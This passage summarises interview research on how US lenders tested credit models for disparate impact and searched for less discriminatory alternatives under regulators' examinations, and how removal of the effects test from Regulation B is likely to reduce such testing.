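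According to the interviews, lenders did this work mainly because of regulators' examinations. Examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, while the federal agency that handles employment discrimination mostly reacts to complaints. A lawyer at one lender said that it searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than because of the risk of a lawsuit, and that without the legal risk there would be no review.

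Examinations also limited what lenders did. One engineer said lenders tested mainly for race and sex, and had little interest in other protected attributes, because this seemed to satisfy regulators. Another said many lenders wanted to be able to show regulators a credible search, which is different from trying to find a better model. A lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing on models that used ordinary credit data, even while the effects test was in force.

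Now that the effects test has been removed from Regulation B, lenders that issue credit cards, car loans and personal loans are under much less pressure to test for disparate impact. The CFPB had already written in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. Testing may now even look risky. One lawyer pointed out that lenders can create legal problems for themselves by testing when the law doesn't require it.

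Lenders will probably keep reviewing features, because disparate treatment is still illegal. They are more likely to cut back on LDA searches, whose main purpose was to meet the effects test. Lenders that also make mortgages, or that lend in states with their own disparate-impact rules, still have reason to search and may find it easier to use one procedure for all their loans. Some may keep searching because a better model can also be more profitable.

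The interviews took place before the rule change, so they show what lenders were doing under the old rules but not how they have responded to the new ones. They also did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.
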